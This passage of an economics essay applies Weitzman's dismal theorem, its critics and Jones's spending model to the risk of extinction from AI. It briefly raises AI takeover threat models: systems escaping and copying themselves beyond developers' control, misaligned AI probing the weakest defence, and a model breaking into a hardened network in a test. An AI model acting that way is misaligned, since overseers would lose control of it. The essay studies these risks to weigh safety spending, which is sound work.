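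Wagner and Weitzman gave AI two or three sentences. They wrote that it was not impossible for robots to reproduce and take over the world, but that this had never happened before, and that if forced to give a probability they would call it "very, very small". The k + n test doesn't support that reasoning. If neither an event nor anything like it has ever happened, n is close to zero, which makes the tail fatter unless strong prior knowledge makes up for it. Wagner and Weitzman offered no such knowledge about machines, and they said they were not experts on the other dangers. Neither the 2009 list nor the 2015 comparison is an analysis of AI, so applying the theorem to AI requires further argument, including an answer to the economists who dispute it.

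### What he thought policymakers should do

Weitzman was much more cautious about policy than his mathematics might suggest. He said the theorem doesn't mean spending 100% of consumption to stop climate change. It points towards tighter limits on emissions than the usual models recommend, but he wrote that he did not know how much tighter they should be and doubted that anyone did. He warned against abandoning cost-benefit analysis because of the theorem, and against treating λ as just another number to look up.

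In 2011 Weitzman compared climate policy to a homeowner's decision about fire insurance. One adviser tells the homeowner that insurance is unnecessary because houses like theirs rarely burn down. Another recommends full insurance. If both seem equally credible, the homeowner shouldn't toss a coin, because wrongly going without insurance costs far more than wrongly buying it. A policymaker who gives equal weight to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model of the climate should likewise lean towards the fat-tailed one.

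Waiting for better evidence is a poor answer to climate change because people can't quickly reverse a buildup of carbon dioxide. If its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialization. But caution can be irreversible too. Weitzman notes that a society might spend a fortune on clean energy and later find that it had not needed all of it.

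Remedies can also have fat tails. Nuclear power, storing carbon dioxide on the ocean floor, and spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could each go badly wrong in ways that nobody can yet measure. Weitzman favoured serious research into spraying particles as an emergency measure, including research into its side effects.

He also thought economists should put less effort into refining estimates of the most likely warming and more into learning even a little about the extremes. He suggested getting a sense of what society might reasonably spend from what people pay for fire, flood and life insurance, and from the roughly 3% of national income that the United States already devoted to a clean environment. These comparisons can't give an exact figure, and a decision about any particular measure would still depend on its cost and on how much it would reduce the risk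 of extreme warming.

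## How far Weitzman's argument holds and carries over to AI

Economists have disputed most of the assumptions behind the dismal theorem, but not its algebra. Whether Weitzman's argument carries over to AI depends on which parts hold up against these criticisms and which of those parts apply to extinction.

### How fat the tail has to be

William Nordhaus designed the damage formula that Weitzman thought too mild for extreme warming. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines officials deciding how far from an earthquake fault people must build. If they plan for the worst earthquake in a century, they set the distance at 100 metres. As they consider rarer and rarer earthquakes, the distance will usually level off. Under the dismal theorem, it would keep growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, and the officials could never settle on the right one. Nordhaus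 thinks the theorem applies to few real problems.

An infinite result requires both a fat enough tail and enough risk aversion. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below some very low level C is proportional to C^m. The price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite only if risk aversion, η, is at least m. Weitzman gets an infinite price for any η above zero because he applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption rather than to consumption itself, which makes the tail much fatter.

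To see how fat the real tail is, Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of more than half within ten years turned up in 1.1% of the observations, mostly because of wars and turmoil in commodity prices. Taking m to be about 3, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4, higher than economists normally observe. (His estimates describe the cumulative chance, for which the threshold is 3.)

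This evidence is weaker than it looks. A tail of Weitzman's kind would look fatter the further out one measured it, and Nordhaus's does. His estimate of m is 4.2 for all the disasters but only 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, which is close to the η of 2 that many economists use. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, so we can't settle the matter with them either way. The countries hit by these disasters could also still trade with the rest of the world, which makes them a poor guide to a disaster that happens everywhere at once.

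Nordhaus's objection to the utility function is stronger. Suppose an asteroid might destroy everything, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. The standard function with η above 1 implies that society should pay however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000, and nobody believes that.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answers that Nordhaus uses the same function in his own climate model. If the function can't be trusted in extreme cases, neither can the model's conclusion that emissions should be cut gradually. That conclusion also assumes that the tail is thin after allowing for every uncertainty about warming and damage, which Weitzman doubts anyone can know.

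Nordhaus had also complained that people who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless possible disasters. Weitzman replied that there were only about half a dozen serious candidates and each might deserve its own rough estimate. AI would be a candidate for both economists, since Nordhaus's examples of exotic tail events include "robotic enslavement".

### A limit on what consumption can be worth

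Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that it makes little sense for an extra unit of consumption to be worth an unlimited amount. If its worth has any limit, the justified spending is finite however fat the tail. A thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one, because it may come with a higher chance of outcomes that are merely bad.

The table compares two forecasts, both with η = 2. In each, consumption stays at today's level unless one of the listed disasters happens. The last two columns give the average value of an extra unit of consumption, compared with its value today, under two limits.

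| Forecast | Chance of falling to 30% of today's consumption | Chance of falling to almost nothing | Average value, limit of 100 | Average value, limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | 20% | none | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Fat tail | 5% | 1% | 2.5 | 101.5 |

The thin-tailed forecast gives people more reason to protect themselves under the lower limit, as Pindyck says, but under the higher limit the fat-tailed forecast gives them over thirty times as much reason. As Weitzman warned, which forecast gives more reason for protection depends on a limit that nobody knows how to set. Pindyck's point still supports the case for precaution, because it means strong action doesn't require a fat tail.

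### An infinite price and a finite budget

An infinite price for the first unit of safety doesn't mean that society should spend everything on safety. *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (Horowitz and Lange, 2014) shows that the best amount to spend is finite where Weitzman's price applies.

Suppose people have one unit to consume now and expect one unit later, but face a 0.1% chance of having nothing later except what they store today. At η = 2, the first small amount they store is infinitely valuable, because it might be all they have. Adding more is worth much less, so the best amount to store is about 6.3% of today's unit. If the chance were one in a million, the best amount would be about 0.63%.

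Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the mathematics but points out that it relies on a safe way to store consumption. Cutting emissions is different, because it improves the odds without guaranteeing anybody anything. Suppose that at very high temperatures T, consumption falls in proportion to 1/T^b and the probability density of warming in proportion to 1/T^h. Expected welfare is then finite only if

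h > 1 + b(η − 1)

Nordhaus's damage formula has a damage exponent b of 2, and a simple model of climate feedback gives a tail exponent h of 2, where a higher h means a thinner tail. With these values, the expected loss is finite only if risk aversion, η, is below 1.5. If η is 2, h must be above 3. If no affordable cut in emissions raises h that far, the expected loss is infinite at every affordable level of spending. Horowitz and Lange likewise say that analysts must consider how well an investment pays off in the futures where people most need it.

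Spending must also be able to change the outcome. Nordhaus notes that if no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, those strikes should not influence policy. The same is true of any part of AI risk that nobody can reduce.

### How society values a catastrophe

Millner thinks the objections about tails and prices fail once the theorem is extended, but that the objection to the utility function succeeds. He tries a function in which relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption approaches zero. Its parameter ν (nu) limits how bad it is to have nothing. Any positive ν gives a finite price, but raising ν from 0.001 to 1 cuts the price by a factor of about 100 million. Raising it further has little effect.

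If utility has a limit, sufficiently unlikely events can't change which of two policies is better. How unlikely they have to be depends on the limit, so society still has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be. Millner shows that adding up individual preferences may not provide a limit, even if each person's losses have one, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

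Catastrophes also change how many people there are. Weitzman's model in effect averages welfare over whoever is alive, and an average over nobody is undefined. Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's welfare exceeds a fixed positive level. An empty world then scores zero, so losing everyone is a finite loss. For AI, how to value an empty world matters more than the dispute about tails, because p is the probability of that outcome.

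Weitzman's claims later became more modest. In a 2014 conference paper, he called the infinite result a theoretical limit that may or may not matter for actual policy, and said it was mainly useful as a "warning flag" that analysts should take extreme damage seriously.

### What scientists learned about extreme warming

Climate change shows how research can thin the tail of a probability distribution. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by at most about 12°C, an uncomfortably high limit, but still a limit. The estimate is an upper limit because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so simply comparing temperatures with carbon dioxide levels overstates how much warming the gas causes.

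Physics gives another reason to doubt the most extreme temperatures, at least for the next few centuries. Millner explains that the time the climate takes to finish warming grows with the square of its sensitivity. In a simple model, warming by any given date is therefore limited, even if eventual warming is not. But the limit keeps rising, and Millner points out that people would have nothing left to consume well before it became infinite.

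The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely range for eventual warming at 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5°C to 4°C in 2021. *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action*, by Freeman, Groom and colleagues, finds that the narrower range may give a policymaker who was not persuaded by the earlier report reason to worry more rather than less.

Precise evidence changes a doubter's estimate more than vague evidence does. Suppose a doubter expects 1.5°C of warming, with a standard deviation of 1°C, and then reads a report whose best estimate is 3°C. If the report's standard deviation is 1.5°C, Bayes' rule raises the doubter's estimate to about 2°C. If the report's standard deviation is 0.75°C, the estimate rises to about 2.5°C. So learning can make the worst outcomes seem less likely and still strengthen the case for action.

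### Extinction is a loss of fixed size

Weitzman's infinity comes from outcomes that can always get worse. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, and people now alive can lose no more than the rest of their lives. The expected loss is therefore the probability p times the size of the loss λ, with no tail of ever-worse outcomes.

This removes most of the disagreement between Weitzman and his critics. Someone who fully agrees with Nordhaus and Pindyck can still accept a large pλ as a reason to spend. But an advocate of AI safety can't use the dismal theorem to claim that the danger outweighs every other consideration. Weitzman's formula for the most a society would pay to remove a risk, pλ / (1 + pλ), does carry over, and it already assumes a limited loss.

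Counting all the people who might ever live brings back something like the infinity, because it makes λ enormous. Considering fates worse than death, such as permanent misery under the control of machines, can also bring it back, because there may be no obvious worst case. Both arguments depend on moral and factual claims that don't follow from the statistics of fat tails.

### What not knowing p does to the case

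In Weitzman's model, uncertainty makes a danger worse because it makes extreme outcomes more likely. But when a loss either happens in full or not at all, only its average probability matters. Someone who is sure the probability is 5% should pay the same amount to remove the risk as someone who thinks 0% and 10% are equally likely.

Vagueness alone therefore doesn't strengthen the case for precaution, but it does make a low p hard to defend. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a sceptic who puts p at 0.01% and a worried expert who puts it at 10%. The average is 5.005%. Lowering the sceptic's figure to zero would reduce the average only to 5%, while halving the expert's would nearly halve it. An average of 0.1%, which is fifty times lower, would require giving the expert less than a 1% chance of being right.

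So the most valuable evidence is about whether the high estimates deserve any weight, and it hardly matters whether the sceptic should have said 0.01% or 0.001%.

The probability being averaged must cover the whole period in question. Suppose the risk of extinction is equally likely to be zero or 2% every year. The average for the first year is 1%, but the chance of extinction within a century is 43%, compared with 63% if the risk were known to be 1% a year. Over long periods, vagueness about the annual risk can even weaken the case for precaution, because every year people survive makes the lower risk more likely.

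Uncertainty about p also makes research into whether the sceptic or the expert is right very valuable, provided the results arrive in time. At λ = 100, a society that had to decide now, using the average estimate of 5%, would give up as much as 83% of a year's consumption to remove the risk. If it could first learn who was right, it would give up at most 1% if it was the sceptic and 91% if it was the expert, or 46% on average.

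Some economists reject the averaging. Millner notes that there are several rival rules for making decisions when nobody knows the probabilities, and that some of them include a dislike of ambiguity. Under the most cautious of these, a person acts as if the worst plausible estimate were true. In this example, that means using 10% instead of 5%, which raises the maximum payment from 83% to 91%. The increase is small because the high estimate already accounted for most of the average.

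### Where AI resembles climate change

AI scores low on Weitzman's k + n test. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so n is close to zero unless one counts today's weaker systems, and k is low because no established principle limits the harm one could do. By this test AI belongs with climate change rather than with asteroids or engineered crops. A low k + n can't make the loss from extinction infinite, but it leaves no grounds for dismissing the high estimates of p.

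Learning may also be slower for AI. The planet's response to carbon dioxide is much the same from one decade to the next, so each new study adds to the last. AI systems change every few months, so a finding about 2024 models may not hold for 2026 models, and p also depends on what companies and governments decide. In Weitzman's terms, n grows but older observations become less informative.

The two dangers differ most in what people would lose by avoiding them. Extreme warming itself brings no large benefit, although the cheap energy that causes it does. AI has a good tail as well as a bad one, since the systems that might kill everyone might also cure diseases and make people much richer. Weitzman's price gives almost no weight to such good outcomes. At η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth a ten-thousandth as much to people who are 100 times as rich. That low weight is reasonable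 for someone buying insurance, but it leaves out most of the reason for building advanced AI, so we can't use a calculation of what safety is worth to determine whether AI is worth the risk.

Weitzman accepted that waiting to see how bad things got would be sensible for a pollutant that clears quickly, such as sulphur dioxide, but not for carbon dioxide. Extreme warming would still take centuries to arrive, while an AI catastrophe could happen faster. In a test, GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about 15 hours to break into a hardened network. A developer can halt a training run in minutes, but people might never regain control of a system that had escaped and copied itself, so waiting is a good policy only if clear warnings come before that point.

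Finally, the hazard may respond to defences. Unlike a rising sea, terrorists and misaligned AI systems might look for the weakest point. Suppose p is 1%, split equally between two routes to catastrophe. Blocking one route cuts p to 0.5% if the hazard doesn't adapt. If an attacker can switch to the other route, p stays at 1%, and the spending achieves nothing until that route is blocked too. Estimates of what safety spending achieves could be badly wrong if they ignore this.

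### A 1% risk worked through

Jones divides a value of life of 10 million dollars by annual consumption of about 56,000 dollars per person and gets a λ of roughly 180, so the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If p is 1%, pλ is 1.8, and the most that society would pay is 1.8/2.8, or 64% of one year's consumption, which is about 36,000 dollars per person.

The 64% would all be spent in a single year, which is unrealistic. If the danger is about ten years away, society can spread the cost over the decade. By then, someone who is 40 now will have 30 years left instead of 40. Jones therefore reduces the value of life to 7.5 million dollars and discounts it for the delay, which makes it equal to about 120 years of consumption.

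λ must be in the same units as the payment. When people pay out of ten years' consumption, the loss has to be counted in decades, so 120 years becomes a λ of 12. Then pλ is 0.12, and the answer is 0.12/1.12, or about 11%. Society would give up at most 11% of its consumption every year for ten years, which is about 6,000 dollars per person a year and 60,000 in all. The total is higher than the single payment of 36,000 dollars, even though less life is at stake, because ten moderate cuts hurt less than one drastic one.

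| p | Most it would pay in a single year (λ = 180) | Most it would pay each year for ten years (λ = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 1.2% |
| 0.4% | 42% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 64% | 11% |
| 5% | 90% | 38% |
| 10% | 95% | 55% |

The ten-year figures are also more reliable because they depend less on η. For a 1% risk, raising η from 1 to 3 lowers the single-year figure from 83% to 53%, but the ten-year figure only from 11% to 10%. The choice of η matters most when a payment makes people much poorer, while the value of p matters in every case.

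Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, applied the same formula to the pandemic. They assumed that victims would otherwise have lived another 14.5 years, with each year worth six years' consumption, which makes λ equal to 87. They found society would give up as much as 41% of a year's consumption to avoid a death rate of 0.81%, and as much as 28% to avoid a rate of 0.44%. Multiplying the death rate p by λ would have given 70% and 38%.

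The United States lost nearly 4% of its output in the pandemic, and Jones puts the death rate at about 0.3%. So people accept large costs to avoid a small risk of death, but this cost was far below the formula's maximum. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison is a reason not to treat 64% or 11% as a budget. Both figures assume that the money would remove the whole risk, which no one knows how to do.

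### Whether this is Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes compare such arguments to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named. A stranger asks a passer-by for ten dollars and promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return. If the passer-by thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the promise is true, handing over the ten dollars saves a thousand lives on average. If the passer-by objects that the chance is smaller, the stranger promises to save more lives. Someone who always follows expected value will end up paying, which suggests that the reasoning is flawed.

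The trick works only if the promised stakes can grow as fast as the probability shrinks. Nordhaus's asteroid example shows that the utility function behind the dismal theorem is vulnerable to it. The AI calculation is not vulnerable as long as it counts only people now alive, because λ is then fixed. At p = 1%, society would pay up to $6,000 per person a year for a decade. That maximum falls to 67 cents at one in a million, and to less than a tenth of a cent at one in a billion.

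The charge is fairer against arguments that rely on future generations. Jones mentions writers who stress that trillions of people may yet live. If ten trillion of them each counted as much as a person alive today, λ would rise from 12 to about 15,000, and society would pay up to 1.5% of its consumption for ten years to remove a one-in-a-million risk. With ten quadrillion people, it would pay up to 94%. Shulman and Thornley object to this kind of sacrifice.

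No exact p separates prudence from Pascal's mugging, but ordinary practice gives some idea. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from how people deal with risks of around 1 in 100,000, and governments routinely regulate risks of that size, so acting on them can't seriously be called a mugging. The charge would be fair at one in a billion, because no one could tell such an estimate from one a thousand times smaller. The polls and forecasts support a p between about 0.4% and 10%, and even the low end is 400 times 1 in 100,000. In remarks published by Quality Digest, Jones argues only that a probability of 1% would justify actions that are "economically large and meaningful". Under his standard assumptions about what spending can achieve, the best amount to spend is zero if p is 0.1%, whereas the victim of a mugging would keep paying.

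The objection has more force against individual programmes. If we count only the 340 million people in the United States and value each life at 10 million dollars, spending a billion dollars on safety is worthwhile even if it lowers p by only three in ten million. No poll or experiment could detect such a small change, and almost anyone asking for money could claim to achieve it. A programme's supporters should therefore have to show that it solves an identifiable part of the problem, such as stopping a model from escaping its developer's computers, before anyone multiplies its effect by the value of every life in the country.

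## How much spending the risk could justify

The 11% of consumption that people would give up for ten years to remove a 1% risk of extinction is an upper limit on justified spending. The best amount to spend depends on how far research, testing and security would lower the risk. Jones made the main attempt to calculate that amount. He assumes that companies will build advanced AI in any case, and leaves out whether faster growth is worth the danger, a question he considered in earlier work.

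### The spending rule

Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and efforts to reduce the risk. At the end of a period, AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. The person chooses x, the amount to spend on safety, to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + [1 − p(x)] × βV

Here y is income, and u is the utility of what is left to consume. p(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises. V is the utility a survivor gets from the rest of life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The model gives no weight to future generations.

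Another dollar spent on safety costs the utility of a dollar's consumption, u′(c), where c is y − x. The gain is βV multiplied by the fall in p. The person should keep spending until the two are equal:

u′(c) = −p′(x) × βV

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the same condition in dollars in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*. If a life is worth $10 million, people should keep spending until another dollar from each of them lowers p by only one in ten million.

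Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives a rule for s, the share of income to spend:

s / (1 − s) = e × p × λ

The left side is the share spent divided by the share consumed. On the right, e is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which p falls when spending rises by 1%. λ is again the value of a life, measured in years of consumption.

For a lower bound, Jones takes e to be 0.01, p to be 1% and λ to be 180, which multiply to 1.8%. We can check this in dollars. For someone who consumes $56,000 a year, 1.8% is about $1,000. Spending 1% more would cost another $10 and lower p from 1% to 0.9999%, a fall of one in a million. At $10 million a life, that fall is also worth $10, so the person should stop at about $1,000.

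The weak point is the 0.01, which Jones calls plausible without offering evidence. Lashkari put two question marks beside it. If the figure were 0.001, the justified spending would fall from 1.8% to 0.18%. The 1.8% is a share of one year's income, because λ is measured in years, so spreading it over ten years would take about 0.18% of income a year.

### What the full model recommends

Effectiveness should fall as spending rises, because people will try the most promising measures first. Jones therefore replaces the fixed e with a curve:

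p(x) = p × [1 − φ + φ × exp(−kx)]

φ (phi) is the share of the risk that money could ever remove. The constant k sets how fast spending removes it, and Jones chooses k through a more intuitive quantity, ξ (xi), which is the share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate. Both φ and ξ are 0.5 in the baseline. As Jones explains in slides from August 2025, this means that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives in ten years and η is 2.

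The table gives the best share of GDP to spend every year until the danger arrives, according to the March 2025 version of the paper. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, p = 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| p = 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| p = 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
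| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count a little | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the last row, Jones adds one future population the size of today's. Each of its members counts twice as much as an average American now, because they would have a whole life ahead of them, while the average American has half of one left.

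Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from 5 to 15 million dollars, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

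These percentages reflect the chosen ranges rather than what anyone knows. A run was as likely to assume that spending a year's GDP would eliminate 90% of the removable risk as 10%, and nobody has evidence that these are equally probable. So the 65% is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP would be right.

The book chapter version of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) keeps the abstract's main claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered. It changes the period in which experts expect the danger from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two".

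### When the best amount is nothing

People should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it gains, which means that u′(y) is greater than −p′(0) × βV. On the curve above, the first unit of spending lowers the risk by k × φ × p. Jones shows that k is roughly ξ times T, the number of years until the danger arrives, and so reaches this condition for spending nothing:

ξ × T × W < 1

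W is the value, in years of income, of removing all the risk that money could remove. In the baseline, money could remove half of a 1% risk, and the rest of a life is worth about 120 years of income, so W is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6. The product is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk, W would be 0.12 and the product 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

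Spending a year's income eliminates a share ξ of the removable risk, and eliminating all of that risk is worth W years of income. A year's income therefore buys safety worth about ξ × W years of income, so the spending is worthwhile only if ξ × W is more than 1. In the baseline it is 0.3. The first dollars spent reduce risk somewhat more than the average dollar, but each still buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety.

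The extra T comes from a mismatch of units. Jones counts the effect of ten years' spending but compares only one year's cost with a value of life measured in years. In the baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP but removes two-thirds of a risk that would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove entirely.

Counting the cost of all ten years cuts the benefit of spending, relative to its cost, to a tenth, so Jones's answers apply to risks ten times as large. It would take a p of 10% to justify spending the 15.8%, and a p of 5% to justify the 8.3%. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile when p reaches about 2.4%. The justified spending falls to zero in every row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to about 5%. It would also be zero in most of the random runs.

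Safety spending could still be worthwhile after this correction, but that depends heavily on ξ, which Jones had to guess. In the baseline, cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point would require spending a year's American output, about 31 trillion dollars. The first few billion could easily do better than this curve implies, because people have tried so little. Spending 10 billion dollars is worthwhile for Americans if it lowers p by three in a million, but on the baseline curve it lowers p by about one in a million. For that spending to be worthwhile, it would have to work about three times as well as Jones assumed, or p would have to be nearer 3%.

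Jones's more modest claims are easier to defend. In the August slides, he says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or 100 billion dollars. To be worthwhile, one year of that spending would have to lower p by three in 100,000, which is a three-hundredth of a 1% risk. Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying in an interview that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", and reports a minimum of 1% of GDP, or more than 310 billion dollars a year. Ten years at that rate would have to remove about a tenth of a 1% risk. The economist Justin Wolfers publicly made the case for spending in September 2026.

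### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones's comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic may persuade readers more than his model does. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a death rate of 0.3%, and many AI experts put the danger from AI above 0.3%.

By the usual figures, the response to Covid-19 was probably worth its cost. A loss of 4% of today's output is about $3,400 a person, or a little over a trillion dollars for the United States. If a typical victim's remaining life was worth 87 years of consumption, as Hall, Jones and Klenow assumed, the response had to prevent about 230,000 deaths to justify that loss. That is less than a fifth of the number of Americans who died, which Jones puts at 1.3 million.

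The comparison is little help in judging how much to spend on AI each year, because the 4% was the total loss over an emergency that Jones acknowledges was short. The same sacrifice spread over ten years would be 0.4% a year.

Covid precautions also differ from AI safety spending in who benefits. Someone who stopped going to restaurants in 2020 lowered their own chance of infection that week. Someone who gives 1,000 dollars to AI safety research gets almost none of the benefit, because it is shared with everyone else on Earth. So people will protect themselves from a virus without being told to, but they will spend far too little on AI safety unless governments make them. AI companies have the same problem. Gilson reports Jones's view that each company sees little point in slowing down alone, since the others would carry on, and that a tax on AI chips could pay for safety research.

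Lashkari adds that people could see who was dying of Covid-19 and what shutting a business cost, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what spending to reduce it would achieve. Lashkari also suggests a comparison with climate change, and puts the share that the United States spends on limiting climate change at roughly 0.6% to 1.2%. That is close to Jones's 1%, but what a country chose to spend doesn't establish how much it should have spent.

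Lashkari also objects that most proposals for making AI safer would slow its development, so a model that treats safety as a separate purchase leaves out the benefits that people would lose or receive later. When Lashkari spoke in July 2025, AI investment was only about 1% of US GDP. A safety budget of 1% of GDP would have roughly matched that investment, and it is hard to see how anyone could have spent that much well at first.

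Lashkari also points out that people learn about the danger as AI develops, while in Jones's model they choose how much to spend only once. A government that can raise its budget next year has less reason to commit 1% of GDP today. But it has more reason to pay now for things it couldn't get quickly after a warning, such as trained researchers and ways of testing models, which take years to develop.

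### Why another model gives larger answers

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, models the choice of a planner acting for all of humanity. The planner can have ordinary growth of 1.75% a year without handing control to AI, or growth of 30% a year under AI with a one-off risk of immediate extinction. With η at 1.5 and future utility discounted by 3% a year, the planner accepts the risk only if it is below 0.28%. With η at 1, the limit is 45%.

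The strict limit of 0.28% is so low because the planner gains almost nothing from growth. At η = 1.5 utility has a ceiling, and people in this model are already at more than 99% of it. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results rest on the odd assumption that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If the minimum were a fiftieth of today's consumption, the same equations would put the limit at about 9%, so the strict limit is much less certain than a figure with two decimal places implies.

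They also calculate what the planner would give up if nobody could stop AI, assuming η = 1, a 1% risk of immediate extinction, and a further 1% risk of extinction after 50 years. To remove both risks, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, and 25% in the case with 30% growth and 3% discounting.

This is much more than the 11% for ten years that Jones's value of life implies for a single 1% risk. One reason is that the planner cares about everyone who will ever live, though it gives later generations less weight, so it would lose an endless future as well as the rest of some existing lives. Another is that people in that future would be extremely rich. After 50 years of 30% growth, they would consume about three million times as much as people do now, and a year of life would bring 2.4 times as much utility.

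The two models also value life differently. Jones uses the agencies' VSL, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years' consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* derives the value of life from its utility function and assumed minimum. This makes a year of life today worth about 11 years' consumption at η = 1 and about 430 at η = 1.5, which is far above any figure agencies use.

Most importantly, the 10% and the 25% are amounts the planner would pay for complete safety. The model has no equivalent of φ or ξ, so it can't be used to work out how much to spend on measures that might fail. Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity is spending far too little on AI safety. They may be right, but that depends on how much further spending would reduce the risk, which they do not estimate.

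### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley assess spending without a spending curve in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, estimate what these would cost the US government over ten years, and apply the test that agencies use for road safety.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in one. Lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At 7 million dollars per life, the lowest of the US Department of Transportation's figures at the time, that benefit is worth 1.27 trillion dollars. If it arrives only after ten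 years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth 646 billion dollars today. The measures the paper proposes to reduce the risk would cost less than 400 billion dollars.

Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to make the test hard to pass. They count no foreign lives, and they calculate that the benefits to Americans alive today, about 517 billion dollars, are enough to pass it. The exception is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and to consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Their own best guess is that the measures would do so in five. Even the lower figure makes the measures about twelve times as effective per dollar as the first spending in Jones's baseline, which is why they can recommend spending that isn't justified under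 the corrected baseline.

Nearly all of the roughly 320 billion dollars they itemise would go on pandemics, with up to 10 billion for AI safety and governance. They estimate that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they prevented only outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19. The whole list could therefore be worth its cost even if the AI spending achieved nothing, so the AI spending needs its own justification. On their assumptions, 10 billion dollars would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000 to be worth spending.

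Shulman and Thornley prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly because voters would accept it. They object to the extreme sacrifices in longtermist policy, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies and pay researchers to abandon slightly risky work. Citizens would vote out a government that imposed these sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would. Longtermists could then try to persuade people to pay for extra protection, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

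### Whether the far future makes the stakes astronomical

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad disputes the premise that preventing extinction now has astronomical value. Many people who accept this premise also believe that humanity faces a high risk of extinction, and he argues that the two beliefs are in tension.

Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r)/r. If people removed all the risk from this century but none from later ones, it would be v/r. The difference is v, whatever r is, so making this century completely safe is worth one extra century, which is a great deal but not astronomical. With a risk of 20% a century, the value of the future rises from four centuries to five. With a risk of 1%, it rises from 99 to 100.

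The value of reducing the risk becomes enormous only if the danger soon passes. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, eliminating this century's risk raises the expected future from 800 centuries to 1,000. Longtermists who believe in such a "time of perils" need a reason to expect the risk to fall so far and stay low. One possible reason is that an aligned superintelligence would protect people from every later danger, but that is a large assumption on which to base a budget. Jones also assumes that the danger comes only once, but this matters much less in his model because people now alive have only decades to lose.

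The same issue determines how to read a surprising result in Growiec and Prettner (2025). *The Paradox of Doom* argues that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in avoiding it. Someone who may die before a project produces benefits has a reason to consume now. Having children weakens that reason for people who care about their descendants, because the children may live to benefit, but extinction would kill the children too. For a family whose size stays constant, the discount rate in the model is the yearly risk of extinction. A benefit 50 years away therefore keeps 95% of its value if the risk is 0.1% a year, but only 36% if it is 2%.

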